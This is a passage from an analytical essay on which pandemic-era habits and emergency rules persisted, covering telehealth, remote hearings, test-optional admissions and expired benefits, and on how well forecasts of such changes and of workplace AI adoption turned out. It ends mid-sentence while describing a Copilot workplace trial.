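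School attendance was slow to recover after the pandemic. The share of American pupils who missed at least a tenth of the school year, the usual definition of *chronic absence*, rose from about 15% in 2018–19 to 28% in 2021–22, when school buildings were open again. Two years later it was about 23.5%, so roughly two-thirds of the rise remained. At that pace, it would take nearly four more years to return to 15%. In England, under a similar definition, the share rose from 10.9% in 2018–19 to 22.5% in 2021–22, then fell to 20.0% in 2023–24.

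Nobody has established why school absence rose. It rose in districts that reopened early as well as in those that stayed remote, so long closures cannot be the whole cause. Parents may have become more willing to keep a child with a cough at home, as health officials had asked them to, and more of them now work at home and can look after the child. Pupils may also have lost the habit of going to school every day, or they may fall less far behind when they miss a day now that teachers post work online. Children who started school after 2021 can help test the habit explanation, because they had no routine for the pandemic to break. If they miss as much school as children of the same age did in the worst years, changed attitudes among parents are a more likely cause than lost habit.

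Anyone who checked only whether schools still taught remotely would have concluded that schooling had fully returned to normal, and would have missed any other lasting changes. Similarly, if a firm withdraws a chatbot, its staff might not resume everything they stopped doing while they had it.

### How the choice of cases affects the count

Five of the six rows in the table have not returned to their earlier level, if business travel is adjusted for inflation. If they are compared with their earlier trends instead, online retail drops out and four remain. Using British rather than American figures for cash would leave three. Treating schooling as one case instead of two would change the count again, so a headline such as "most pandemic habits lasted" depends heavily on how the list was drawn up.

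The cases are linked. Public transport lost passengers partly because people work at home, and business travel shrank partly because the same people got used to video calls. Treating home working, less commuting and fewer business trips as three separate lasting changes therefore counts much of the same change three times.

Habits that vanished quickly are also easy to miss, because researchers soon drop survey questions about things nobody does any more. Hardly anybody still asks how many households disinfect their shopping, for example. Lists of pandemic changes therefore tend to overrepresent those that lasted. The table omits practices that depended on emergency rules, such as telehealth and the waiving of university admissions tests, because lawmakers and universities largely decided whether they survived.

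Relying on long statistical series introduces a bias in the other direction, toward finding little lasting change. The Census Bureau has measured online retail since 1999, and by 2020 shoppers were already so familiar with it that being pushed to use it taught them little. Practices that hardly anyone had tried in 2019 had more room for lasting change, but few of them were reliably measured before the pandemic.

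## Emergency rules that became permanent and those that expired

Some pandemic practices, such as seeing a doctor by video or applying to university without a test score, could last only while the rules allowed them. A rule usually ends for everyone on the same day, whereas people give up a habit one at a time. Whether a rule survives depends heavily on whether the law makes it expire or continue by default. Suppose a divided legislature passes a bill on a given subject only 30% of the time. A rule that needs a bill to continue then has a 30% chance of surviving, and a rule that only a bill can end has at least a 70% chance, even if legislators like both rules equally.

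An emergency rule that permits something may cost the government nothing, while one that provides a benefit needs new money at each renewal. People who would lose out if a rule expired can also defend it more easily if they already have a trade association than if they are scattered and have never met.

### Telehealth in Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, paid for very little telehealth (care by video or telephone) before the pandemic. Patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved clinic to speak to a distant doctor by video, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). In March 2020 the government waived these conditions. Patients anywhere could have appointments at home, often by telephone, and more kinds of clinician could bill for them.

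In the second quarter of 2020, 46.7% of patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used telehealth at least once. By the second quarter of 2025, only 12.5% did. The level before the surge is less certain, because KFF's figure of 6.9% is for the first quarter of 2020, which includes the surge's first weeks. The persistence ratio, the share of the increase that lasted, is 14% with that baseline and 27% with a baseline of zero, so the true ratio lies in between.

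Telehealth's share of Medicare outpatient visits fell even further, from over 40% in the first months of the pandemic to about 5%, according to Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* found that in other medical records the share rose from about 1% in 2019 to a peak of 17% in April 2020, and has stayed around 4–6% since 2022.

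These averages combine specialties that differ widely in their use of telehealth. Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025) analysed Medicare claims for patients aged 65 and over in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*. From January 2021 to June 2024, telehealth made up 5.3% of visits in a group that included orthopaedic surgeons and eye doctors, 9.1% in primary care and many other specialties, and 43.8% in behavioural health (psychiatry and psychology).

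*Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for mental health care. Telehealth's share of claims was 2.1% before the pandemic, 54.4% from March to December 2020 and 42.9% from 2021 to 2023, a persistence ratio of 78%. That ratio is probably a little high because COVID was still spreading widely at the start of the last period. Even so, mental health care kept far more of its increase in telehealth than medicine as a whole. The payment waivers covered all specialties in those years, so the most likely reason is that a therapist can do most of the job by video, unlike a surgeon examining a knee.

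### Six extensions and two lapses

The waivers were originally due to end with the federal public health emergency. Ferrante and Goodman explained in *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities* that Medicare's administrators had no authority to continue most of them after that. Congress therefore had to act, and it has done so six times.

| When Congress acted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the end of the emergency |
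| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025, after a 43-day lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| Early 2026, after a brief lapse | 31 December 2027 |

The December 2022 law mattered most because it separated the waivers from the emergency, as McDermott+'s *2023 Consolidated Appropriations Act Extends Select Telehealth Flexibilities* explains. The emergency ended five months later. The waivers lapsed twice because Congress had attached them to government funding bills that it failed to pass on time, not because it had decided to stop paying for telehealth. National Law Review's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 60 to 40 to end the first lapse as part of a deal to reopen the government. Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers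 Extended Through 2027* reports that Congress covered the second lapse retroactively, as it had the first.

Telehealth use fell when Medicare payment for it first lapsed. Mehrotra and colleagues found that, in the first 17 days of October 2025, telehealth's share of visits in a large network of health systems fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare. It fell by 13% among patients in private Medicare plans, which could still cover telehealth. The researchers attribute the decline to doubt about whether Medicare would pay later. Most clinicians evidently expected that it would, so a permanent end to payment would probably cause a much larger fall.

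Mental health care was largely exempt. In December 2020 Congress had permanently allowed patients to receive it at home, in cities as well as rural areas. A requirement for occasional in-person visits is due to begin in January 2028, after several delays.

As of December 2026, most of the other waivers remain temporary. A bill to make several of them permanent has support from both parties, but as of March it had no date for a vote. Cost may be one obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the latest extension would cost $3.8 billion, and a permanent change would cost more over time. According to ASHA (2026), an association of speech and hearing specialists that lobbied for the extension, the waivers no longer share a deadline with government funding, so another accidental lapse is less likely.

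### Prescriptions and licences

A separate waiver let doctors prescribe controlled drugs, such as Adderall and Xanax, to patients they had never examined in person. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) introduced it in March 2020 and extended it four times. On 2 December 2026, a month before the waiver would have expired, the agency announced a permanent replacement (DEA, 2026). A Las Vegas psychiatrist quoted in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) said that expiry could have forced one rural patient to drive six hours for treatment.

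The permanent version has more conditions than the temporary one. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) requires doctors to obtain a special registration, keep more records and check databases of patients' earlier prescriptions. Only certain specialists may prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs it covers, including Adderall. The DEA received 6,475 comments on its proposal and dropped a plan to make doctors check every state's database. Telehealth lobbyists still argue that parts of the rule could restrict access (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*). A 2008 law had provided for such a registration, but it took the pandemic and a series of deadlines for the DEA to create one.

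Most of the emergency waivers of medical licensing rules, by contrast, expired. American doctors generally need a licence in the state where the patient is, and all 50 states waived at least some licensing rules during the emergency, according to Healthcare Dive. AIS Health's *How Will Interstate Telehealth Licensure Waivers’ Expiration Impact Medicare Beneficiaries?* (2022) reports that Medicare patients' telehealth visits across state lines rose tenfold in one quarter, from 17,286 to 171,754. In *What Eliminating Barriers to Interstate Telehealth Taught Us During the Pandemic*, the Bipartisan Policy Center expected only about a dozen waivers to outlast 2021, although a few states, including Arizona and Florida, had passed permanent laws that let out-of-state doctors register.

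Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, compared three states whose waivers expired in mid-2021 with five that kept theirs. They followed 55,845 pairs of patients and out-of-state clinicians who had met at least once by video. Where the waiver had expired, the odds that a pair met again in the following year were 24% lower, and 35% lower among pairs more than 200 miles apart. Bressman and colleagues conclude that patients tended to stop seeing the clinician altogether.

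The waivers may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of states may have differed in other ways. The odds of an in-person visit fell by 27% and those of a video visit by only 10%, even though in-person visits in the doctor's own state never required a waiver. Many clinicians may also not have known that the rules had changed. The end of a waiver, like a return-to-office order, changes behaviour only if people know about it or somebody enforces it.

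Medicare payment and cross-state licensing both supported video visits, but they had different outcomes. Doctors everywhere can earn money from video visits that Medicare covers. A doctor who treats only local patients, however, gains nothing from cross-state licensing and may face new competitors. The patients who benefited from cross-state licensing were few and widely scattered.

### Remote court hearings

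California's courts began holding hearings by video under emergency orders in 2020. In 2021, the legislature authorised remote civil hearings until July 2023, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A bill to extend the authorisation to 2026 failed in 2022, when its sponsor asked colleagues to vote against it because of an amendment. The legislature then renewed the rules for a year or two at a time. The legislature's *Senate Bill No. 174* (2026) extends the rules to January 2032 and, from 2027, requires judges in most civil cases to give a reason when they order someone to attend in person.

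The rules did not become permanent sooner because court workers and public defenders objected, according to CalMatters (2024). A union representing about 15,000 court workers said that court reporters cannot always hear well enough to produce an accurate transcript, and public defenders argued that video dehumanises defendants and witnesses. Supporters pointed to a survey in which 96% of users reported a positive experience. In a later round, 56% of the responses came from court workers, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report Shows Strong Support for Remote Court Proceedings* (2026). That round had only 44,526 responses in a year with nearly 1.75 million remote proceedings, so the survey is weak evidence of the average defendant's experience.

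Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Court Hearings Earn Permanent Spot After Pandemic’s End* (2023) lists eight other states that had already made remote operations permanent by May 2023, including Texas and Michigan. Most states allow remote hearings without requiring them, but in June 2022 Minnesota made them the default for many noncriminal cases, according to NCSC (2024), a research organisation for state courts. Courts in many states can write such rules without a vote by the legislature.

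### University tests and takeaway cocktails

Before the pandemic, just under half of American four-year colleges let applicants choose whether to submit scores from the SAT or ACT, the main admissions tests. Test centres closed in 2020, and by the next admissions round more than 1,700 colleges did not require scores, up from roughly 1,000. Many called the change an experiment that would last one to three years.

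More than 80% of four-year colleges still did not require test scores in 2025, but many of the most selective ones have restored the requirement. MIT did so in March 2022. Dartmouth followed in February 2024, and Yale, Brown, Harvard and Caltech did the same within about two months, although Yale also accepts some other exams. Princeton announced in October 2025 that it would require scores again from the 2027–28 admissions round. Looking only at the most famous colleges would therefore understate how widely the change has lasted.

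Evidence from the test-optional years contributed to these reversals. Dartmouth's researchers found that test scores predicted first-year grades better than high school grades did, and that some applicants from poorer backgrounds had withheld scores that would have helped them get in. A college that accepts most of its applicants has less use for test scores, and it may lose applicants if it requires them.

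Very few states let bars and restaurants sell takeaway cocktails before March 2020. Governors began allowing it that month to help businesses whose dining rooms had closed, and more than 30 states allowed it at some point. Iowa made the change permanent in June 2020 and Texas in May 2021, and by 2024 more than 20 states had done the same. New York's permission ended abruptly with its state of emergency in June 2021. Liquor shops opposed its return, but restaurants regained it in April 2022, with a new expiry date.

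### Benefits that ended

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year, from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also extended the full amount to families who earned too little to owe income tax. The families of about 60 million children received half the money in monthly payments from July to December. The increase cost a little over $100 billion. It expired because Senator Joe Manchin refused to support the bill to extend it, and the governing party needed every one of its votes in the Senate. Child poverty, by a measure that counts taxes and benefits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic payments had also stopped.

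The emergency rule that kept people enrolled in Medicaid lasted three years. Medicaid insures Americans on low incomes, and states normally remove people who no longer qualify or fail to return their forms. From March 2020 the federal government gave states extra money on condition that they removed almost nobody. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme rose from about 71 million to 94 million. In December 2022 Congress set the rule to end on 31 March 2023, in the same law that extended telehealth for two years. States then removed more than 25 million people, most of them for incomplete paperwork rather than proven ineligibility. By late 2024 enrolment was about 79 million, so about a third of the rise remained, partly because several states had opened Medicaid to more adults. The 2022 law also kept a weaker version of the rule for children, which generally requires states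 to cover them for 12 months at a time.

A third benefit was a larger tax credit for health insurance bought through the government's marketplaces. Congress created it in 2021 and later extended it through 2025, according to CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 1834* (2026). It then expired, although insurers and hospitals had lobbied to keep it. Restoring it for three years would have cost about $80.6 billion, according to the CBO estimate quoted by the blog ACA Signups.

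### Expiry dates, organised groups and evidence

Nearly all of these rules were temporary at first, so an expiry date alone cannot explain why some ended and others did not. But it did matter in close cases, such as the larger child tax credit, which ended because its supporters were one vote short. If Congress had made the larger credit permanent in 2021, its opponents would have needed a majority to repeal it. Similarly, Medicare's permanent telehealth rules for mental health care stayed in force when its other telehealth waivers lapsed in October 2025.

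Organised support explains more about which rules lasted. The American Medical Association (AMA) had wanted permanent telehealth rules since long before the pandemic, according to its *Medicare telehealth coverage renewed for two years*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* that in November 2026, after industry protests, Medicare postponed a cut in payments to companies that monitor patients remotely. Restaurants were also organised, whereas the parents who received the child tax credit had no association of their own. But insurers and hospitals, which are among the best-organised lobbies in Washington, still failed to save the insurance credits.

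Evidence gathered while a rule was in force had less influence on whether it lasted than one might hope. Studies of the monthly child payments soon found that fewer families went short of food, and most found little effect on parents' employment, yet the payments stopped. Congress made telehealth for mental health care permanent after only nine months, before there was much research. A 12-month study found that remote hearings in Texas took longer, according to NCSC, but the state kept them because they also widened access.

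Research probably helped telehealth by easing the fear that Medicare would pay for video appointments on top of ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this, because total visits fell slightly more in the specialties that used telehealth most. Inside Health Policy reported that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of the two-year extension of December 2022 at about $2.4 billion, which was lower than earlier estimates. Lobbyists took this as a sign that CBO had begun to treat telehealth as a substitute for in-person visits. Not all the evidence is favourable. McBain and colleagues found that monthly spending on outpatient mental health care rose from about $71,100 to $87,800 per 10,000 patients, after adjusting for inflation, while the number of claims barely changed.

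Evidence had the clearest influence at the selective universities. They had data on their own students, would bear the consequences of a bad choice and could change the rule without anyone else's vote.

### Higgs's argument that crises enlarge government

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows through emergencies. In a war or depression, the public demands action, and the government takes on new powers and spending. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, so it remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war and never stopped. Agencies and their clients defend the new programmes, and court rulings set precedents. Higgs put particular weight on ideology, because people come to accept what they have seen the government do.

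The pandemic fits this account only in part. Federal spending rose from about 21% of national income in 2019 to 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2024. About a fifth of the increase remained, and more than half of that remainder was interest on the national debt. The largest emergency programmes ended roughly on schedule. The extra $600 a week for unemployed people stopped in July 2020 and its $300 successor in September 2021, while the main loan scheme for small firms closed in May 2021.

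Many of the emergency rules that became permanent lifted restrictions. Patients can see a doctor from home, litigants can appear by video, and restaurants can sell takeaway cocktails. Medicare now pays for more kinds of appointment and the DEA has added paperwork, but these changes fall far short of the growth in state power that Higgs described.

Higgs's defenders could reply that a lapsed programme still leaves a precedent, and they may be right. Congress sent cheques to households in 2008 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2020. But until the next crisis, nobody can test whether the pandemic's programmes left a precedent too.

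### What would have predicted the outcome

The feature that best separates the survivors from the rest was visible at the start: how much the rule would cost the public budget.

| Rule | Yearly public cost | Organised supporters | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare telehealth | About $2 billion | Doctors, telehealth firms | In force until the end of 2027 |
| Remote prescribing | Very little | Doctors, telehealth firms | Permanent from 2027, with new conditions |
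| Cross-state licences | Very little | Telehealth firms | Mostly expired |
| Remote hearings in California | Small | Court leaders | In force until 2032 |
| Optional admissions tests | None | Most colleges | Kept by most colleges, but not by many of the most selective |
| Takeaway cocktails | None | Restaurants, distillers | Permanent in more than 20 states |
| Larger child tax credit | Over $100 billion | Few | Expired after one year |
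| Continuous Medicaid coverage | Tens of billions | Hospitals, insurers | Ended after three years, with a weaker form for children |
| Larger insurance credits | About $27 billion | Insurers, hospitals | Lapsed after five years |

The prediction that cheap rules would last and expensive ones would end is right for eight of the nine, if optional tests count as lasting. The prediction that rules with organised supporters would last is right for six, and the prediction that every temporary rule would expire is right for only four.

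The score of eight makes the test look better than it is, because the test was chosen after the results were known. Any dividing line between $2 billion and $27 billion a year would give the same score, so the cases do not establish where the limit is. None of the cases involves a rule about a fast-changing technology, so they are only a rough guide to temporary rules on AI.

Cost does not explain why most cross-state licensing waivers expired. They cost governments almost nothing, and they probably expired because each state had to act separately and local doctors had little reason to ask for more competition. Cost also does not explain why Harvard restored its test requirement while most colleges did not. That depended on how much each college needed the information from test scores, which an observer in 2020 could have guessed from the share of applicants it rejected.

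## How well forecasts made during the pandemic turned out

Predictions that people wrote down in 2020 and 2021 test whether lasting changes look different from temporary ones at the time. This is a harder test than finding a rule that fits outcomes already known. A useful forecast should also beat simple extrapolation, such as assuming that the old trend will resume or that the latest figure will stay the same.

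### What people planned to do

Salon and colleagues recorded people's post-pandemic plans in a 2020 survey, before vaccines were available, and most of those plans can now be compared with what happened.

| | Before | Expected afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working from home at least a few times a month | 24% of workers | 40% | 38% of full-time employees worked at home for some or all of the week in the year to August 2026 |
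| Public transport | – | Nearly 40% fewer commuting trips | 22% fewer trips of all kinds in 2024 than in 2019 |
| Buying durable goods online at least a few times a month | 59% of adults | 63% | Online share of retail sales near its earlier trend |
| Business flights | – | Over 40% of business travellers would fly less | Business travel spending perhaps 15% lower in 2024 than in 2019, after inflation |
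| Personal flights | – | Fewer | More air passengers in total in 2024 than in 2019 |
| Eating in restaurants at least a few times a week | – | Over 20% fewer people | Restaurant sales above their 2019 level by 2021, helped by takeaways and higher prices |

The forecast for home working was nearly right. The forecast for public transport also looks good. Commuting had made up about half of all trips, so a 40% fall in commuting alone would have cut the total by about 20%, close to the actual 22%, although other kinds of trip may have changed too. Shoppers expected to buy durable goods online only slightly more often than before. Their expectations predicted later shopping better than that summer's sales figures, which were about six years ahead of trend.

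People predicted their own home working well, partly because they had recently tried working both at home and on site, and partly because of how the questions were worded. Salon, Mirtich and colleagues (2022) explain in *The COVID-19 pandemic and the future of telecommuting in the United States* that they first asked whether people expected to have the option of working from home, then asked only those who said yes how often they expected to do so. About half of workers did not expect to have the option, and in a later round more than half of that group said they would like to work from home at least sometimes. Asking only what people wanted would therefore have produced a forecast roughly 25 percentage points higher.

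When respondents were asked again, the forecast got worse. By autumn 2021 the expected share had risen towards 50%, further from the actual share. The smaller sample may be one reason. *COVID Future Panel Survey* (Chauhan, Bhagat-Conway and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 2,728 of the original 9,265 respondents took part in the third round, though the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Workers may also have expected more freedom than their employers later allowed.

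Plans based on fear, such as many of the cuts in personal flying, were the least reliable. Salon and colleagues had asked people for their reasons, so a reader could have discounted those cuts in advance. Plans are also poor guides when people have never faced real prices for what they plan to do. Researchers at the consulting firm McKinsey note in Project Syndicate's *The stickiness of pandemic-driven economic behavior* that 30–50% of consumers say they intend to buy sustainable products, but these products typically make up less than 5% of sales.

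### Forecasts of remote work

In January 2021, Barrero and colleagues forecast that 22% of workdays would still be worked from home. They based this on workers' reports of what their employers planned for "2022 and later", and they had told the workers to report the plan, not their own preference. That spring they lowered the forecast to 20%. The actual share in mid-2026 was 26%, so both forecasts were too low and the revision made the error larger.

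The 22% forecast was still much closer than simple extrapolation. Extending the pre-pandemic trend would have given 9–10% for mid-2026, and assuming the December 2020 level would last would have given about 50%. Workers' wishes, at roughly twice what employers planned, were also far too high. But averaging the two extrapolations, which needs no survey, would have given about 30%, as close to the 2026 figure as the 22% forecast was.

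How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the measure. Both the forecast and the outcome for Barrero and colleagues come from their own survey, and other surveys find less home working. Forecasts can also agree on the level of home working but disagree on how much it will rise. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), a paper still being revised in October 2022, used a model to predict that one in five workdays would be at home, up from one in seven. That is almost the same level as Barrero and colleagues forecast, but a rise of only 6 percentage points. Barrero and colleagues started from 5%, so their forecast implied a rise of 15 to 17 points.

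The McKinsey researchers made no numerical forecast of home working, but they predicted which of various habits would last by considering whether consumers, companies and governments had reason to keep them. Writing as vaccines arrived, they correctly expected remote schooling to fade for younger children and leisure flying to recover. They also expected people who had bought exercise equipment, games and furnishings to keep spending more time on activities at home. Even if that is right, it is a forecast of how much people use such things, not how many more they buy.

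### Companies that bet on the surge

Some executives invested heavily on the basis of similar expectations. Shopify, a Canadian company that supplies software for online shops, roughly doubled its staff between 2019 and 2021. In July 2022 it cut about a tenth of its jobs. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that the company had bet that online shopping's share of spending would permanently jump ahead by five or even ten years, but that the share had returned to roughly the level pre-pandemic data suggested.

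American figures support that explanation. Five years of growth at the earlier pace would have added about four percentage points to the online share of retail sales. In spring 2022 the share was only 1.3 points above its trend, which put it about a year and a half ahead.

Meta depends on advertising, so it gained from the boom in online shopping. It had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022, then cut more than 11,000 jobs that November. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that he had raised investment because he expected the growth to be permanent. He also blamed an economic downturn, stronger competition and the loss of data for targeting advertisements.

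Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and online classes, announced a $400 million factory in Ohio in May 2021. In February 2022 it cancelled the factory, cut about 2,800 jobs and replaced its chief executive, John Foley, who conceded that it had expanded too fast. But its revenue, which had risen from $0.9 billion in the year to June 2019 to $4.0 billion in the year to June 2021, was still $2.7 billion in the year to June 2024, so more than half of the increase remained. The factory depended on new buyers every year, but a bike lasts for years, so someone who bought one in 2020 could go on paying for classes without needing another bike.

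The forecast behind a losing bet may still have been reasonable. Suppose expanding would earn a company $3 billion if the surge lasted and lose it $1 billion if the surge faded. Expanding is then worthwhile if the surge has more than a 25% chance of lasting. Lütke described Shopify's decision this way, as preparing for a surge that might last, while Zuckerberg said he had believed it would.

These three companies are also well known because they were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such bets fail. Their errors were not independent either, since all three relied on the same surge in online activity. The cases still show that people with money at stake can mistake a peak for a new trend.

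### Tests of expert judgement

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), from a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested social scientists' predictions more systematically. In May 2020, 86 teams received just over three years of monthly American data and predicted the next 12 months. They could choose from 12 measures, covering life satisfaction, emotion on social media, political support and polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In November, 120 teams received data that now included the start of the pandemic and predicted the following six months.

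The organisers scored each forecast by its *mean absolute scaled error*:

$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average month-to-month change in the earlier data}}$$

If support for a party had typically moved by one percentage point a month and a team's forecasts were off by three points on average, the team scored 3. Lower scores are better. Average scores ranged from about 1 to nearly 6 in the first tournament, depending on the measure, and from 0.8 to 4.2 in the second.

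This score is harsh, because it compares errors made during a pandemic with the ordinary monthly changes before it. A fairer comparison is with three simple methods that predicted the same months: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past) and a straight line fitted to earlier data. The scientists beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second, all of which concerned racial or gender bias. For political polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line had about half the scientists' error.

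Beating all three methods is a demanding standard, because nobody knows beforehand which will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and on seven in the second. In the first tournament, they beat 802 members of the public on four measures and did no better on the other eight.

About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling any data, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used the historical data did better, and simple models did better than complicated ones. Teams were slightly more accurate if they had published research on the topic or had earlier experience of forecasting tournaments, but their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

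Having more data improved forecasts more clearly. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average score for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 in the May forecasts to 1.99 in the autumn ones, an improvement of about a fifth. The May forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the next six, so forecasting further ahead was not the main difficulty. Many measures had swung away from their usual levels at first and then begun to return.

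Experts did worse when they had only their intuition. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues surveyed 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, in April and early May 2020 for *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023). They asked whether things such as loneliness, trust and violent crime would rise or fall in the United States. Six months later, the scientists were right about the direction 50.5% of the time across ten topics, no better than chance. After a year, with data for only five topics, they were right 35.1% of the time. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well.

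Accuracy varied widely by topic and over time. After six months, 89% of the scientists had correctly predicted a rise in depression, but only 13% had correctly predicted the direction of change in life satisfaction and 17% in loneliness. After a year, only 9% were right about depression. Most scientists made the same mistakes, so 717 people answering questions on five topics provide far less evidence than a reader might expect from so large a group. The scientists may also have scored worse because Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from spring 2020, when lockdowns had already begun. A scientist who correctly thought that the pandemic had made people lonelier would still have been wrong to predict a further rise.

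Scientists were hardly more accurate in hindsight. In autumn 2020, another 270 scientists estimated what had happened over the previous six months and were right 51.9% of the time. Hutcherson and colleagues also examined 719 statements that psychologists had made to the news media early in the pandemic. Nearly half came with no justification, and about a quarter were outside the speaker's field.

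Forecasters of the disease itself had similar trouble. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. Subject knowledge did help in one survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Recchia, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* that the experts' predictions for the end of 2020 were more accurate than the public's, although the experts still greatly underestimated how far the pandemic would spread.

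Across all these cases, simple extrapolation did best where there was a long, steady data series, as in online retail. Asking people about their own plans did better where they had just tried something new and the questions accounted for who would make the decision. General expertise added little to either method.

### Forecasts of AI at work

In June 2020, Brynjolfsson predicted that many more people would work remotely and use machine learning after the pandemic, Stanford HAI reported. Both happened, but much of the growth in AI use came from chatbots that appeared more than two years later. The forecast also had no numbers, which makes it harder to score than recent forecasts of AI at work.

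*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected predictions from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, including predictions of the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the median answers as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. A quarter of the experts expected more than 30% by 2030, and a tenth expected more than 40%. Forecasters with a strong record on other questions gave similar answers to the experts, while the public's median was 10%.

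The experts may have started from too low a figure. The panel's organisers put the share at 2% in September 2024, but another estimate put it at about 4.1% that November. The forecast for 2030 is nine times the first figure but only a little over four times the second. If the second figure was right, the median forecast for 2025 implied no growth from late 2024. One of the social scientists' mistakes in May 2020 was to rely on the latest available figure during rapid change.

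Companies have a better record over short periods. The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and use had reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reported. A forecast of no change would have been less accurate, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put use at 18% around the turn of the year.

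Businesses' earlier record of predicting AI adoption is less clear. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and recently close to expectations. According to TechInformed's summary, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. However, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* shows the share rising from 3.7% to 5.4% between September 2023 and February 2024, an increase of nearly half. The early shortfall may therefore depend on how researchers averaged the data.

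Changes in measurement can outweigh the forecasting errors. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, which almost doubled the reported rate. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) notes that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The organisers of the expert panel will settle its question with a future edition of one particular survey or a similar study, so a forecast for 2030 could look right or wrong because of the wording that researchers choose that year.

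Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect employment. In the same research, executives expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Employers' plans predicted home working more accurately than workers' wishes did, which is a reason to give the executives' forecast more weight. But employers in 2021 were describing a policy they controlled and had already tried. Executives predicting the effects of future AI systems have neither advantage, and their position is closer to Zuckerberg's in 2020.

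Forecasts of AI's wider effects stay close to past trends. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. The economists' reasons included slow adoption and historical experience.

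Such caution would have helped Shopify, but it can fail when the technology changes quickly. Economists on average gave a nearly 40% chance to a "slow" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The best public models had passed that level on METR's software tests by November 2026. However, the scenario also covers robots and other skills, and requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people.

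None of these forecasts estimates how many current users will stop. The Census Bureau's figures record only the net change in use. If 5% of firms started using AI and 3% stopped, use would rise by two percentage points, and a forecast of a two-point rise would look accurate even though it missed every firm that stopped. The 2020 surveys asked people what they would do once COVID-19 was no longer a threat, when the pressure to change would be gone. A similar survey about AI would ask employees how often they would use it if their employer stopped requiring it or paying for it, and ask employers whether they plan to stop doing either.

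## Experiments that give people AI or take it away

Employees who say they would keep using AI if nobody required it may be wrong. Researchers can check by giving AI to people chosen at random, or by watching people who suddenly lose it. Some of these studies also test whether people end up more or less able to work without it.

### Habits that one worker can change alone

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, when Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The firms gave it to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months and let them choose whether to use it.

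Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Those with Copilot then spent 1.3 hours less. This average includes people who hardly touched it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimate the saving for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Their figures imply that having a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users:

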